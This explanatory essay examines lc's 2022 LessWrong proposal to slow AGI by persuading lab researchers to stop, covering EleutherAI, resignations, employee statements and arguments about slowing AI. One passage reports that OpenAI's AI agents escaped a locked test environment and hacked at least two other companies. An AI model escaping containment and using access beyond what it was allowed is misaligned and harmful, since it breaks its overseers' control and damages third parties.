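# lc's "What an Actually Pessimistic Containment Strategy Looks Like" and activism aimed at AI labs

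## What did lc propose in 2022, and what was it a reply to?

A pseudonymous user called lc published the essay "What an Actually Pessimistic Containment Strategy Looks Like" on 5 April 2022 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Many of the forum's members expect companies to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work, and some think it will probably kill everyone. lc wrote for those who also doubted that anyone would learn to make AGI safe in time. lc argued that they should try to delay it, and that one obvious way was to talk to the researchers building it and persuade them to stop.

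"Containment" in the title means this kind of delay. (One reader had expected an essay about confining a running AI system so that it cannot affect the outside world, and suspected that the title had put others off for the same reason.)

### The situation in early 2022

ChatGPT would not be released for almost eight months. The companies that LessWrong members worried about most were DeepMind (now Google DeepMind), a London firm owned by Google's parent company; OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the language model GPT-3; Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded the year before; and Facebook's AI research group. Members feared that capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful, was advancing much faster than alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend.

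The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, was working on alignment before any of these labs existed. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky also started LessWrong. On 1 April 2022, about three days before lc's essay, he posted "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". He wrote that MIRI had not solved alignment, that nobody else's programme would work in time, and that humanity's chance of survival was close to zero.

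It is hard to stay motivated when doubling the chance of survival only takes it from about 0% to about 0%, so Yudkowsky suggested measuring success in "dignity", the logarithm of the odds of survival (the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving). Each doubling of the odds earns one point, so going from one chance in 10,000 to two in 10,000 earns the same point as going from a third to a half.

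Much of his practical advice consisted of warnings. He told readers not to assume that a favourite scheme would work merely because everyone was doomed otherwise, not to lie about how much hope there was, and not to break ethical rules for plans that would fail anyway. He also told them not to go wailing through the streets, because that would associate a true belief with people who cannot control their emotions. He said that fighting a little longer meant dying with a little more dignity, and he did not tell anyone to give up.

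The date led some readers to ask whether Yudkowsky meant it. Jeffrey Ladish (2022), in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, replied that he had heard Yudkowsky say nearly all of it on other days. A MIRI colleague, in a comment that Yudkowsky endorsed, said that only the title and the last answer were jokes, and that MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk. When the same colleague surveyed MIRI's researchers a year earlier, only five answered. They put the chance of a disastrous outcome from AI at between 66 and 98 per cent, so Yudkowsky seems to have been gloomy even by MIRI's standards. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI said it now expected to give policy and communications a higher priority than research.

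Yudkowsky came close to lc's subject in "Death With Dignity" when he imagined DeepMind and Anthropic both taking the danger seriously and backing off. Facebook's researchers would then destroy the world, perhaps a year later. He counted this as a more dignified end but showed little interest in the extra year for its own sake, whereas lc's argument is about what such a year is worth.

lc's essay seems to be a reply to Yudkowsky's "Death With Dignity", published three days earlier, but only by allusion, since it names neither Yudkowsky nor his post. It refers to people on the site with "little to no hope" for existing safety efforts and complains that they would rather lie down and die than take direct action. That is unlikely to be a coincidence so soon after Yudkowsky's post. lc had seen the post and commented under it, telling a confused reader that Yudkowsky meant it and that the April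 Fools framing was "diplomatic cover".

lc's post also differs from Ladish's reply to Yudkowsky, which appeared a day later. lc wanted the pessimists to do something else with their time, whereas Ladish thought his strategy was identical to Yudkowsky's. He agreed that people should maximise the log odds of survival and objected only to the mindset. "Dying with dignity" sounded to him like a terminally ill patient accepting the end. He preferred an expression from the card game Magic: The Gathering, in which a player who is losing badly "plays to their outs" by working out which unlikely cards could still win the game and planning for those.

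### The argument from Iran

lc began with Israel. On lc's account, Israel believes that Iran has been covertly developing nuclear weapons and might well use them against it. (lc left open how accurate this belief is.) Israel has built an elaborate system of missile interceptors, and some people think these would stop much of an Iranian attack. Israeli planners are less confident, and the country is very small. So Israel also tries to delay the Iranian programme. It gets its allies to impose sanctions, sabotages facilities, and tries to convince nuclear researchers to defect.

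lc gave several answers to the objection that it is pointless for Israel to try to stop Iran from getting the bomb because Iran will get it eventually. Iran might never get it, or might get it only after the people now living in Israel have died of other causes. Even if the bomb is coming soon, each day of delay adds a day to the life expectancy of every living Israeli. Only this last answer works for someone with no hope at all, and it is the one lc applied to AGI.

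lc also considered the worry that pressure would harden Iran's resolve, and did not think much of it. Discouraging people generally does discourage them, lc wrote, and Iran was already working on the weapon. This seems to me the sort of claim that needs evidence, and lc gave none.

A commenter pointed out that the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita's game-theoretic models predicted the opposite for sanctions, namely that they would destroy the opposition to nuclear weapons inside Iran.

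lc then turned to AGI. Many LessWrong members believe that AGI, whoever builds it, would be much worse than an Iranian bomb, and lc thought this held even from the viewpoint of a fiercely anti-Iranian nationalist. Some of them also have almost no hope for alignment research, which corresponds to the missile interceptors in lc's analogy. lc added that nobody had given a good reason to think that building a nuclear weapon takes more genius than building AGI. If persuading scientists to leave has had some success against nuclear programmes, it should be worth trying against AGI. lc concluded that the more pessimistic people are about alignment, the more of their time they should spend on slowing AGI down. lc wanted this done alongside alignment research, whose underlying purpose was to prevent or delay a catastrophe, not to produce "a complete mathematical model of agents".

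Because the strategy relies on the talent premise, it can work only for a limited time, as lc accepted in the comments. Delay works while progress depends on insights that a few labs discover and publish. lc agreed that once everyone knows AGI can be built for one to ten billion dollars, DeepMind has nothing left to publish that would speed things up, and persuading its researchers achieves little.

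Other commenters objected to the analogy itself. One wrote that Israel is a state and does not answer to Iranian law, whereas lc was proposing a "ragtag amateur effort" against something that powerful governments regard as a national interest. lc doubted that Congress or the State Department cared that much about AGI in 2022. Private companies were doing most of the work, and they employed the kind of people who tend to worry about human extinction, so lc expected them to be easier to reach than a government programme.

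Another objection is harder to answer with the analogy, because an Iranian bomb offers Israelis nothing, while AGI might turn out very well. One commenter rejected lc's conclusion for this reason, and noted that building a safe AGI first is another way to prevent a dangerous one. Delay therefore has a downside, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how likely the bad outcome is.

### What a year's delay is worth

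A rough calculation shows how much depends on that probability. It is an illustration and does not come from lc's essay.

Let p be the chance that AGI kills everyone, and suppose that persuasion delays AGI by one year without changing p. About 8 billion people are alive. If AGI is going to kill them, each gets roughly one more year, so the expected gain is p × 8 billion years of life. If AGI is going to be beneficial, the delay does harm, because about 60 million people die in a typical year and those who die while waiting miss its benefits. Call the extra years of life that each of them would have gained G. The expected cost is (1 − p) × 60 million × G, and delay comes out ahead when

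G < 133 × p / (1 − p).

| Chance that AGI kills everyone | Expected life-years gained by a year's delay | Expected deaths before a beneficial AGI arrives | Delay wins unless each of those people would have gained more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 billion | 54 million | 15 years |
| 50% | 4 billion | 30 million | 133 years |
| 90% | 7.2 billion | 6 million | 1,200 years |
| 99% | 7.9 billion | 0.6 million | 13,000 years |

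Someone near Yudkowsky's end of the range can favour delay even if they are very optimistic about what a good AGI would do for medicine. At 10 per cent, that optimism would rule out favouring delay, at least on these grounds, because a beneficial AGI that cured cancer and heart disease and slowed ageing might well give people more than 15 extra years. This is why lc addresses the argument to pessimists. The length of the delay doesn't affect the break-even point, since halving it halves both the years gained and the years lost. At 99 per cent, a one-hour delay is worth about 900,000 years of life. This kind of calculation is behind lc's remark that every hour without the catastrophe is one that billions of people get to live.

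The calculation assumes that researchers do nothing useful with the extra year. If a year of alignment research cut the risk from 10 per cent to 9, an expected 80 million more people would survive AGI's arrival, while an expected 55 million or so would die waiting for a good one, so delay would look attractive to an optimist too. (The delay could also raise the risk, if it put less careful people in the lead.) The calculation also leaves out future generations. A delay that doesn't change p does little for them, but a small reduction in p might matter more than everything in the table.

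lc and Yudkowsky also differ here on the value of delay. Yudkowsky's measure counts only changes in the odds of survival, so a year's delay that leaves those odds unchanged earns no dignity points. By lc's reasoning, the same year is worth nearly 8 billion years of life to a sufficiently pessimistic reader.

### The organisation lc asked for

lc was surprised to learn, in informal conversations, that this way of thinking was "quasi-taboo", a description that several readers disputed. People who had devoted their lives to preventing an AI catastrophe were not setting up outreach programmes or supporting nonviolent resistance aimed at DeepMind's researchers. lc knew of no earlier LessWrong post on the subject and found the gap a little suspicious, since there might be a good reason for it. The likeliest explanation, lc thought, was that people considered such strategies infeasible or too risky.

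To give critics something concrete to discuss, lc described one attempt, a polite argument with members of EleutherAI, a collective that releases open language models. But lc was mainly asking for an organisation that could do this properly. One person having one conversation cannot tell whether it worked. An organisation could talk to the same researchers more than once and run A/B tests, trying different approaches on similar groups and comparing the results. It could employ people to judge whether a line of research was really bringing AGI closer. It could also help researchers find other careers, since lc suspected that some of them did not know what else they could work on.

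lc saw a further advantage in the choice of audience. Warning the general run of machine-learning researchers about AGI might attract some of them to it, because it sounds powerful and exciting. People at DeepMind and OpenAI were already working on it, so lc thought that there was nothing to lose by talking to them. That goes too far, since a clumsy approach could make them less willing to listen to the next person.

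lc did not feel able to found the organisation and begged someone else to do it, appealing especially to people who wanted to do alignment research but did not think themselves clever enough for the mathematics. Several readers offered to help, and one circulated a spreadsheet on which volunteers could find each other. Another urged lc to send the idea to the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that had just held a competition for project ideas.

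lc proposed organised persuasion and career help, and the essay doesn't call for street protest or legislation. lc remarked that political activism need not involve waving flags and chanting, and that some activists have goals and achieve them. The essay doesn't propose violence either, though its analogy invited that misreading, because Israel's campaign against Iran has included sabotage and, allegedly, the killing of scientists. One commenter asked readers not to try anything of the kind on AI researchers. lc took from the Israeli example the value of delay and the idea of persuading scientists to leave.

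### Reception

The essay was popular immediately and has remained so. By April 2025 its vote score was 679, the third highest of any LessWrong post from 2022. The two posts above it were Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", with 929, and alignment researcher Paul Christiano's response to that post, with 898. "Death With Dignity" had 354.

Rafael Harth (2022) took up the theme the same day in *The case for Doing Something Else (if Alignment is doomed)*, which listed four approaches with an outside chance of preventing disaster. One was to convince a significant part of the field to work on safety instead of capabilities, which Harth classed as an entirely social problem. This is a milder request than lc's, because researchers would change jobs but stay in the same field.

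The order was reversed in LessWrong's annual review, in which members vote on which older posts have lasting value. According to the *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*, "Death With Dignity" came second and lc's essay 29th. Of the 5,330 posts published that year, 161 finished with a positive score. Katja Grace's "Let's think about slowing down AI", a much longer essay from December 2022, came fourth, so the lower ranking of lc's essay probably does not mean that voters had lost interest in delay.

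lc's essay nearly missed the vote, because a post needs at least one written review to qualify and for a while nobody had supplied one. One of the two reviewers who eventually did called it "blindingly obvious" and said that the idea had spent too long outside the range of acceptable discussion. Yudkowsky had since helped to change that with an article in *Time* magazine, the reviewer added, but lc had got there first.

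## Can AI researchers be persuaded to stop?

### The argument with EleutherAI

lc had tried this once, with EleutherAI. Volunteers started the collective in 2020 on the chat service Discord, to build language models like the ones OpenAI kept to itself and give them away. They worked on image generators too. In a history of its second year, EleutherAI describes methods that took at least tens of thousands fewer hours of computing to train than OpenAI's DALL-E. lc thought that the group's behaviour before 2022 had probably done more damage than OpenAI's. Someone at the Long-Term Future Fund, which pays for work on AI risk, recalled turning down a grant application for EleutherAI because it looked mostly like capabilities research.

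lc's complaint was about a blog post from April 2021 on rotary embeddings, a way of telling a language model what order its words come in. Models like GPT-3 turn each word (or piece of a word) into lists of numbers, including a "query" and a "key". They multiply one word's query by another word's key to decide how much the first word should draw on the second. That product ignores order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" look alike. Rotary embeddings treat the numbers in pairs, as arrows on a flat surface, and turn each arrow by an angle that grows with the word's position. If q and k are the arrows for words at positions m and n, φ is the angle between them beforehand, and θ is the turn per position, the product becomes

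|q| |k| cos(φ + (m − n)θ).

Position now enters only through the distance m − n, so two words three places apart are related in the same way wherever they appear in a text.

Jianlin Su and colleagues at a Chinese company first described the method, in Chinese. Eight EleutherAI authors, including Leo Gao, later explained it in English, tested it, and reported that it matched or beat the alternatives. lc objected to their publishing this at all, because a technique that improves language models may also bring AGI closer.

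Most of the people involved already agreed that AGI research was dangerous, which surprised lc. Their Discord server had an alignment channel, and much of the talk was jokes from LessWrong's corner of the internet. lc wrote in the alignment channel that they seemed to be "speeding up the deaths of everyone on the planet". Members replied with a post they kept for such occasions. lc had already read it, told them it made no sense, and explained why a little extra time matters. lc then argued politely with Gao and a couple of others for about an hour. By the end, according to lc, some members had admitted that the rotary embeddings post was bad, and some had admitted to a possibly unhealthy interest in publishing cool things, however dangerous.

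lc had "no idea" whether the conversation did any good in the long run but suspected that it had. Soon afterwards EleutherAI started trying to use its models for alignment research, where previously it had said that somebody else might. But it had already alluded to such plans in writing, so it may well have done this anyway. lc is also the only witness cited for the admissions. The story makes it believable that some capabilities researchers will sit through this argument and concede parts of it, at least if they half agree beforehand. It is very weak evidence that they will then do anything differently.

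### What happened to EleutherAI and Gao

The regret, if sincere, came too late to affect the spread of rotary embeddings. Google used them in PaLM, a very large language model announced the same week lc's essay appeared. Meta used them in Llama in 2023 and credited EleutherAI's models as the inspiration. Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team adopted them too. So lc had picked an influential piece of work, but it is much less clear how much that work sped up AI development, since the method was already public and the labs had other ways of encoding position.

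EleutherAI continued to work openly. Six months after lc's essay, Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), including Gao, described with some pride, in *EleutherAI*, how the group did its research entirely in public, so that anyone could watch and contribute at every stage. In 2023 the group released Pythia, a family of models with copies saved throughout training, which lets safety researchers study how models learn. lc might have welcomed that purpose, even though EleutherAI was still publishing its work.

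Some members of EleutherAI changed course more sharply. Connor Leahy, who founded and led EleutherAI according to Clearer Thinking (2023), became chief executive of Conjecture, an alignment company. Within months Conjecture had a policy of withholding research that might be dangerous to publish. It invited other organisations to adopt something similar, and several were supportive in conversation, but none publicly committed. Leahy has also spoken to capabilities researchers at other AI companies about the risks, which is close to what lc wanted an institution to do. One member said in an interview that five core people had changed jobs as a direct result of being in EleutherAI, and that four of them went into alignment. That is a better record than lc had after an hour on Discord. The member attributed the job changes to EleutherAI's standing among machine-learning researchers, who would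 listen to colleagues more readily than to outsiders.

Gao joined OpenAI. In a LessWrong discussion in 2025, Gao wrote that racing to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) before anyone knows how to stop it killing everyone "seems really bad", and wished the labs could coordinate not to. Gao went further in July 2026, in a comment attached to *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of AI companies. Gao wrote that the world was in a "deadly race", that no actor was willing to stop unilaterally, and that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

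Gao now says in public much of what lc said in the Discord channel, while working for a company that lc wanted people to leave. lc can't take much credit for Gao's opinion, since Gao's group already accepted the danger in 2022. The hard part is persuading researchers who accept the danger to stop their work.

### Approaching people who don't agree

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, wrote the top comment on lc's essay. He pictured an activist telling a capabilities researcher "Screw you for hastening the apocalypse" and getting a similar answer back. The researcher would then be more inclined to dismiss the next person, even if that person had better arguments. Byrnes said that with a magic wand he might well make the top AGI researchers stop, at least until safety research had caught up, but he didn't think people should go out and directly try to achieve it. He preferred patient teaching,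 good-faith argument when the subject came up, and research that would make the case more rigorous. (Some reasonable people, he noted, had followed all the arguments and still put the chance of doom below 10 per cent.)

Another commenter had grown up among advocates of cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them. The commenter wrote that dozens of brilliant and passionate people had argued for it, had only made it look more fringe, and had then blamed the public's stupidity. According to a further comment, if activists keep repeating a position, even politely, researchers may conclude that everyone around them is engaged in an ideological power struggle and stop treating what they hear as argument.

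Byrnes thought that lc had got away with being blunt at EleutherAI because its members were already convinced of the danger. lc agreed, and said this was why the approach had been so direct. Another commenter doubted that lc's opening line would go well at DeepMind, pointing out that most capabilities researchers there and at OpenAI did not share EleutherAI's beliefs. lc accepted this too, said that outreach would have to be tailored to each lab, and wanted to experiment. These are reasonable answers, but lc had only tried the approach on people who already accepted the danger, and so had no evidence of how it would work on the people who mattered most.

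One commenter who supported lc's idea had argued against it for years. The commenter compared AGI to a version of climate change in which the only recognised experts were petroleum engineers and oil executives. In that situation, it would be foolish to antagonise the industry and better to win over its experts first. The commenter changed sides partly because the likely date of AGI had moved from around 2040 to around 2030, which left less time to win anyone over.

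Opinion inside the labs has changed a lot since then. Many people at the labs have signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the signatures made on 28 July 2026, akrolsmir (2026) counted 1,134, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) gave the total as 1,324 a few days later. The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and one signatory at Anthropic wrote that the current pace was not yet dangerous.

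Activists may have contributed to this, but the signatories' comments mostly give other reasons, such as how quickly the models are improving and how hard companies are competing. A Meta engineer cited an incident from the week before. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the breach had forced the company to pause its own model training, which is a larger effect than any conversation with a researcher is known to have had.

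### Who leaves, and who replaces them

A commenter asked lc what would happen if outreach persuaded DeepMind's researchers, who took alignment "a little bit seriously", to stop. Researchers at Meta who didn't care about alignment might build AGI instead. More generally, nobody could persuade everyone in the field to leave, and the people who left would be the ones most worried about safety.

lc did not want genuine alignment researchers to leave. As for the rest, lc thought that sympathy for alignment counted for little if their daily work brought AGI closer. By the same logic, lc wrote, Israel should not persuade Iranian nuclear scientists to quit, because that would remove a check on their more radical colleagues. lc also expected many converts to keep their jobs out of inertia, and thought they could then push their employers towards safety work. The first part of this works for an ordinary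 engineer with no say over how a lab behaves. It works badly for senior people who do have a say, and several of those have in fact left.

Dario Amodei and other researchers left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021, partly over safety, and founded Anthropic, which by 2026 was one of the strongest AI developers. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. His warnings drew enormous attention, but Google kept developing AI. In 2024 Jan Leike, who co-led an OpenAI team working on the control of very advanced AI, resigned and publicly complained that OpenAI was putting products ahead of safety. OpenAI dissolved the team, and Leike joined Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI the same year because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. He refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, at the risk of losing most of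 his family's wealth. After press coverage, OpenAI released former employees from such promises.

Kokotajlo's departure therefore changed a company policy and made it easier for others to speak. None of these resignations visibly slowed a lab down, and two of them supplied a competitor with talent. The Iranian analogy leaves out this possibility, since a nuclear scientist who defects does not usually start a rival bomb programme.

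Pay also makes it easier for researchers to stay. One commenter doubted that engineers would take a 75 per cent pay cut to leave AGI work, and asked what else they were supposed to do.

The replacement objection applies even if the people who leave are no more careful than those who stay. A commenter argued that Iran had a limited supply of nuclear engineers and centrifuges, whereas AI had unlimited researchers in neighbouring fields who could retrain, and unlimited labs to hire anyone DeepMind and OpenAI let go. lc replied that many companies used machine learning but very few were bringing AGI closer. In lc's view, the hard part was a series of intellectual problems that only a team like DeepMind's could solve, and that team published its insights mostly for status, so its members might agree to stop. Another reply was that second-tier labs were a tenth as effective as DeepMind because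 they lacked sufficiently talented people.

A rough calculation shows how replacement and selective departure fit together. (Again, it is an illustration and not lc's.) Suppose everyone at the leading lab stops, and a rival three months behind builds AGI instead. For someone who puts the chance of extinction at 90 per cent, those three months are worth an expected 0.9 × 8 billion × 0.25 = 1.8 billion years of life. So replacement shrinks the benefit without abolishing it. But if the rival is less careful, the chance of extinction goes up. Let p be the original chance, t the delay in years, and L the number of years that people would otherwise have left to live. The delay is then worth having only if the increase in risk is smaller than

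p × t / L.

With L at about 40 years, this is roughly half a percentage point, and nobody can compare two labs that precisely. Someone who starts at 99.9 per cent can ignore the problem because they have only a tenth of a point left to lose. But for most other pessimists, selective departure looks like the more serious objection.

### lc's condition in 2026

lc had conceded that delay stops working once everyone knows how to build AGI and lacks only the money. Strictly speaking that point has not arrived, since nobody has shown that today's methods lead all the way to AGI. But the situation is much closer to it than in 2022. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have models near the front, and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only months behind. A single lab that stopped would buy months at most, and its staff could do nothing about models already on other people's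 computers. Nor is there much appetite at the labs for withdrawing such models. When other companies signed a letter defending them in July 2026, Anthropic stayed off it but, as Willison reports, said that it had never advocated a ban.

lc's remaining hope was scarce talent, and AI is starting to supply that as well. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first stage of model training at Anthropic, wrote in a comment copied by akrolsmir that the models themselves do more of the work every month, including experiment design and analysis. If that continues, a researcher who resigns may not need a human replacement.

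Persuading individual researchers to leave therefore looks like a considerably weaker way to delay AGI than it did when lc proposed it. The objection that they would be replaced doesn't apply to persuading them to support a slowdown that binds every lab. In *Pacing the Frontier*, the signatories say that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. In the 2025 discussion, someone doing capabilities work at Anthropic took a similar view of their own job. They thought a global moratorium lasting decades would probably be better than the present course. They said they would probably quit if large fractions of people at other labs felt similarly, but they didn't believe that was the case, and stayed.

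### Speaking out without leaving

That discussion began when two LessWrong members made an easier request of lab employees than lc had. They addressed people who had joined a lab to make it safer but would prefer a ban on AGI to the present race. They said these employees could keep their jobs, and even keep competing, but should say publicly that a ban would be better and press their employers to allow such statements without retaliation. They wanted everyone else to praise those who spoke and be deeply sceptical of the motives of those who didn't.

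The main argument was that a ban needs many people to support it at once, and each is more willing if they know that the others are too, but silence hides how much support exists. The two also thought that people who work inside a lab gradually come to defend whatever they happen to be doing, and that a public commitment offers some protection against this. One of them described asking friends at labs to make such a statement. The friends agreed with it in private but feared losing face with colleagues or losing their jobs.

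Neel Nanda, who works on safety at Google DeepMind, disagreed. He thought a ban was politically unrealistic, and he did not think alignment was so hard that every other plan was doomed. He expected that if he spoke out, either nobody would notice, or his colleagues would notice and senior people might come to see safety researchers as radical troublemakers. In the second case, he would lose influence over decisions he could actually affect. He was more sympathetic to changing opinion inside a lab, such as through a widely shared internal memo. He also said he would be "pretty shocked" if anyone could find more than 50 lab employees, out of thousands, who would ask for everyone to be shut down, themselves included.

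Nate Soares, MIRI's president, thought Nanda underestimated the effect such statements would have. Elected officials had noticed that people at the labs warned of danger without asking anyone to stop them, and concluded that they didn't mean it. Soares thought that even a dozen respected people at one lab could change what their colleagues felt able to say. If a company stopped its researchers from talking to the media because they had mentioned in passing that the race was crazy, he would take that as a reason to work elsewhere. Nanda considered this normal for a large company and weak evidence of how the rest of it behaved.

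A former employee of OpenAI and DeepMind who had once agreed with Nanda now sided with Soares. They remembered a vague fear of speaking publicly at both companies, often with nothing concrete behind it. Others had doubts about the request itself. One researcher who had signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause now thought the call premature, because early calls could use up the political will needed for a later, better-timed pause. Another commenter worried that a norm of speaking out would put people under pressure to say things more extreme than they believed.

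*Pacing the Frontier* tested some of this a year later. Far more than 50 people signed, including Nanda, but the statement was much milder than a request to be shut down, so it doesn't refute his prediction. A few signatories went further in their comments. One OpenAI researcher was afraid of every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future, and a manager at Anthropic called the industry's course "insane and suicidal". The fear of speaking also seems real. Nearly a quarter of the signatories akrolsmir counted (267 of 1,134) withheld their names, even though Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta also signed, which should have made the statement about as safe to sign as such a statement can be.

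## Should people who fear AI oppose the labs or cooperate with them?

### The dispute over "taboo"

Lab employees were uneasy about asking AI companies to slow down, and lc thought that pessimists outside the labs avoided the subject too. The essay now calls the idea "quasi-taboo", but an early comment quotes it as "taboo", a word that readers argued about.

One commenter had discussed the idea with various people for five years, and pointed out that people can take a proposal seriously and still reject it. Another felt no inhibition either, but was surprised that so few people talked about something so obvious. Others knew exactly what lc meant. One described a reluctance that was hard to put into words, and compared it to being asked about all the tinned food by a shop clerk early in the Covid pandemic. Another thought the community had an unwritten rule against making enemies of powerful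 groups, and that Byrnes was enforcing it by advising people to treat capabilities researchers as future allies. lc withdrew the word and said only that the idea had met "a lot of weird resistance".

These accounts are compatible, because longtime members can discuss something in private for years while newcomers find nothing in writing and assume they shouldn't ask. But people also had reasons for their resistance, mostly that the labs were friendly.

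### Reasons for staying on good terms

The commenter who had once compared AI researchers to petroleum engineers argued that pessimists should not call for bans until they had expert support. Governments find it hard to limit emissions even though climatologists are almost unanimous about the damage, and AI had no comparable group of independent experts. Pessimists could try to build an independent field of AI risk studies, the commenter wrote, but convincing the industry's own experts would leave them in a stronger position than climate campaigners.

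The commenter gave this up because they expected AGI sooner and because they no longer relied on the assumption behind "until then." That assumption was that bans would get easier as AGI approached, because alarming demonstrations would alert people to the danger. Four years later, the assumption looks partly right. Lab employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* soon after the break-out at OpenAI in July 2026, but that statement stops well short of a ban.

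Even after changing sides, the commenter feared what lone activists might do and wanted a well-coordinated group to do the outreach, after a lot of planning. This worry is known as the unilateralist's curse. If ten people independently consider the same harmful stunt, and each has a one in ten chance of misjudging it as helpful, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. The others then share the reputational damage.

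Another commenter said that in a crisis, officials turn to the experts they already trust and may accept drastic advice from them, as they did with Covid lockdowns. Several groups working on AI policy hoped to be those experts, and the commenter worried that a record of stirring up trouble might disqualify them. Such caution was common. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, people in AI safety spent years talking privately to researchers, executives and policymakers, and deliberately left the public out.

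In August 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander, who had read lc's essay, made the fullest case for staying on good terms with the labs. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, he imagined a world in which Exxon and Greenpeace belonged to one "fossil fuel community" and went to the same parties. He wrote that AI safety worked like that, with two of its biggest teams inside DeepMind and OpenAI. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had written a doctoral thesis on superintelligence in 2007, and most of the $580 million that Anthropic had just raised came from people convinced by its promises about safety.

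Alexander thought the alliance between safety advocates and the labs was worthwhile. The labs funded their safety teams well and gave them access to the latest models. Some were listening to a proposal for a common policy on publishing dangerous results. Safety research also needed recruits, and most would come from a wider field of AI researchers who were neutral or friendly. If safety advocates tried to stop AI research, those researchers might come to see them the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists.

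He also thought that a campaign of shame would mostly hurt the companies capable of feeling shame, which is the problem of selective departure applied to whole labs. He asked whether readers would prefer OpenAI to build superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook to build it in 2044. Tougher US regulation raised the same question about China in 2048. (He said that he had made the dates up.)

Alexander evidently expected his readers to prefer OpenAI, but his argument is good only for moderates, not for the more pessimistic people lc was addressing. Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction at 90 per cent under OpenAI. By the earlier formula for a less careful rival, p × t / L, four more years justify accepting nine percentage points of extra risk. Only ten points remain, so this person should choose Facebook unless it makes extinction almost certain. For someone who puts the chance at 20 per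 cent, four more years justify only two extra points, and a noticeably more careless lab would add at least that much risk.

Alexander was open to some kinds of slowdown. He could imagine the big companies welcoming rules that let only them work on AGI, and only very slowly. As "a sort-of-libertarian" he hated the idea, but he would accept it. He thought a deal with China sounded really hard, but when he told AI policy people so, they asked whether it was harder than alignment, and he conceded the point.

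### If alignment is hopeless, is a ban any less so?

Harth had asked much the same question in April 2022, in *The case for Doing Something Else (if Alignment is doomed)*. He imagined someone who is more than 99 per cent sure that their own approach to AI safety will fail, knows of several very different ones, and recommends that everyone stick with the first. He wrote that MIRI's position was not obviously different. Presumably Yudkowsky thought the alternatives were even worse, but Harth could not see how anyone could be confident of that when so few people had tried them.

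The usual answer was to point to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more infectious or dangerous to study them, and which governments had not banned even after Covid. Harth quoted a commenter who told the optimists to get that ban first and then move on to the much harder problem of AGI. One of Harth's readers thought this was a fair test because anyone who tried it would meet many of the same obstacles.

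Harth replied that hardly any of the people worried about AI had worked on a gain-of-function ban, so the lack of one was weak evidence of what they could achieve. He also pointed out that if a campaign succeeded after eight years, it might be too late to apply the lesson.

In a later discussion, other people questioned the comparison. One noted that the US government had already imposed a costly and unprecedented policy of denying AI chips to China, and had done nothing on that scale about dangerous virus research. The chip controls do show that Washington will intervene in AI on a large scale, but its motive was to stay ahead of China, which may make it especially reluctant to stop AI development. Another participant suggested that Covid had been terrible for people but had, if anything, made governments more powerful, whereas a superintelligent AI would threaten governments too. A third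 objected that one failed ban is a very small sample, and that people should look for other cases before drawing firm conclusions.

### Grace's answers

Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, supplied some of those cases. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, agreed with lc that there had been a quasi-taboo. She had spent months collecting people's reasons for not trying to slow AI down, including Alexander's, and answered them one by one. Her own answer was only a tentative yes.

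She first argued that societies regularly hold back valuable technologies, out of caution or on moral grounds, as they have with nuclear power, genetically modified food, human cloning and geoengineering. US regulators stopped human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease was killing half a million people a year worldwide. Countries with very different cultures often adopted similar restrictions without a treaty. These cases are good evidence that a commercially valuable technology can be stopped. They are weaker evidence about AGI, because few of them offered a decisive military advantage, and the main one that did, nuclear weapons, spread to several countries before anyone agreed to limit them.

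Grace's reply to the fear of losing a race was more original. In an arms race, each side can give up one unit to build weapons, and a side that builds alone takes ten units from the other. Each side then does better by building, whatever the other does. She changed the game so that building might also destroy everything, in which case each side would lose ten units. The payoffs to one player are as follows.

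| Chance that building destroys everything | Both build | Only you build | Only they build | Neither builds | Your best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1 | +9 | −10 | 0 | Build |
| 50% | −6 | −1 | −10 | 0 | Do what they do |
| 100% | −11 | −11 | −10 | 0 | Don't build |

If d is the chance of destruction, building alone is worth 9 − 20d, which is negative once d exceeds 45 per cent. If a rival builds, building too is worth −1 − 10d and holding back is worth −10, so building is better until d reaches 90 per cent. Between 45 and 90 per cent, each side wants to build only if the other does, so two sides that trust each other can both stop.

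Grace stressed that the numbers were invented. One of them probably makes her case look weaker than it is, since she treated extinction as no worse than losing to the other side. If extinction were ten times worse, the lower threshold would fall from 45 per cent to about 8, and she reports that the median AI researcher in surveys put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5 to 10 per cent. So governments and labs would not need to be extreme pessimists for stopping together to make sense, but they would need to believe that the risk is substantial and that their rivals believe this too. A government that thinks the risk is negligible will see itself as being in an arms race and act accordingly.

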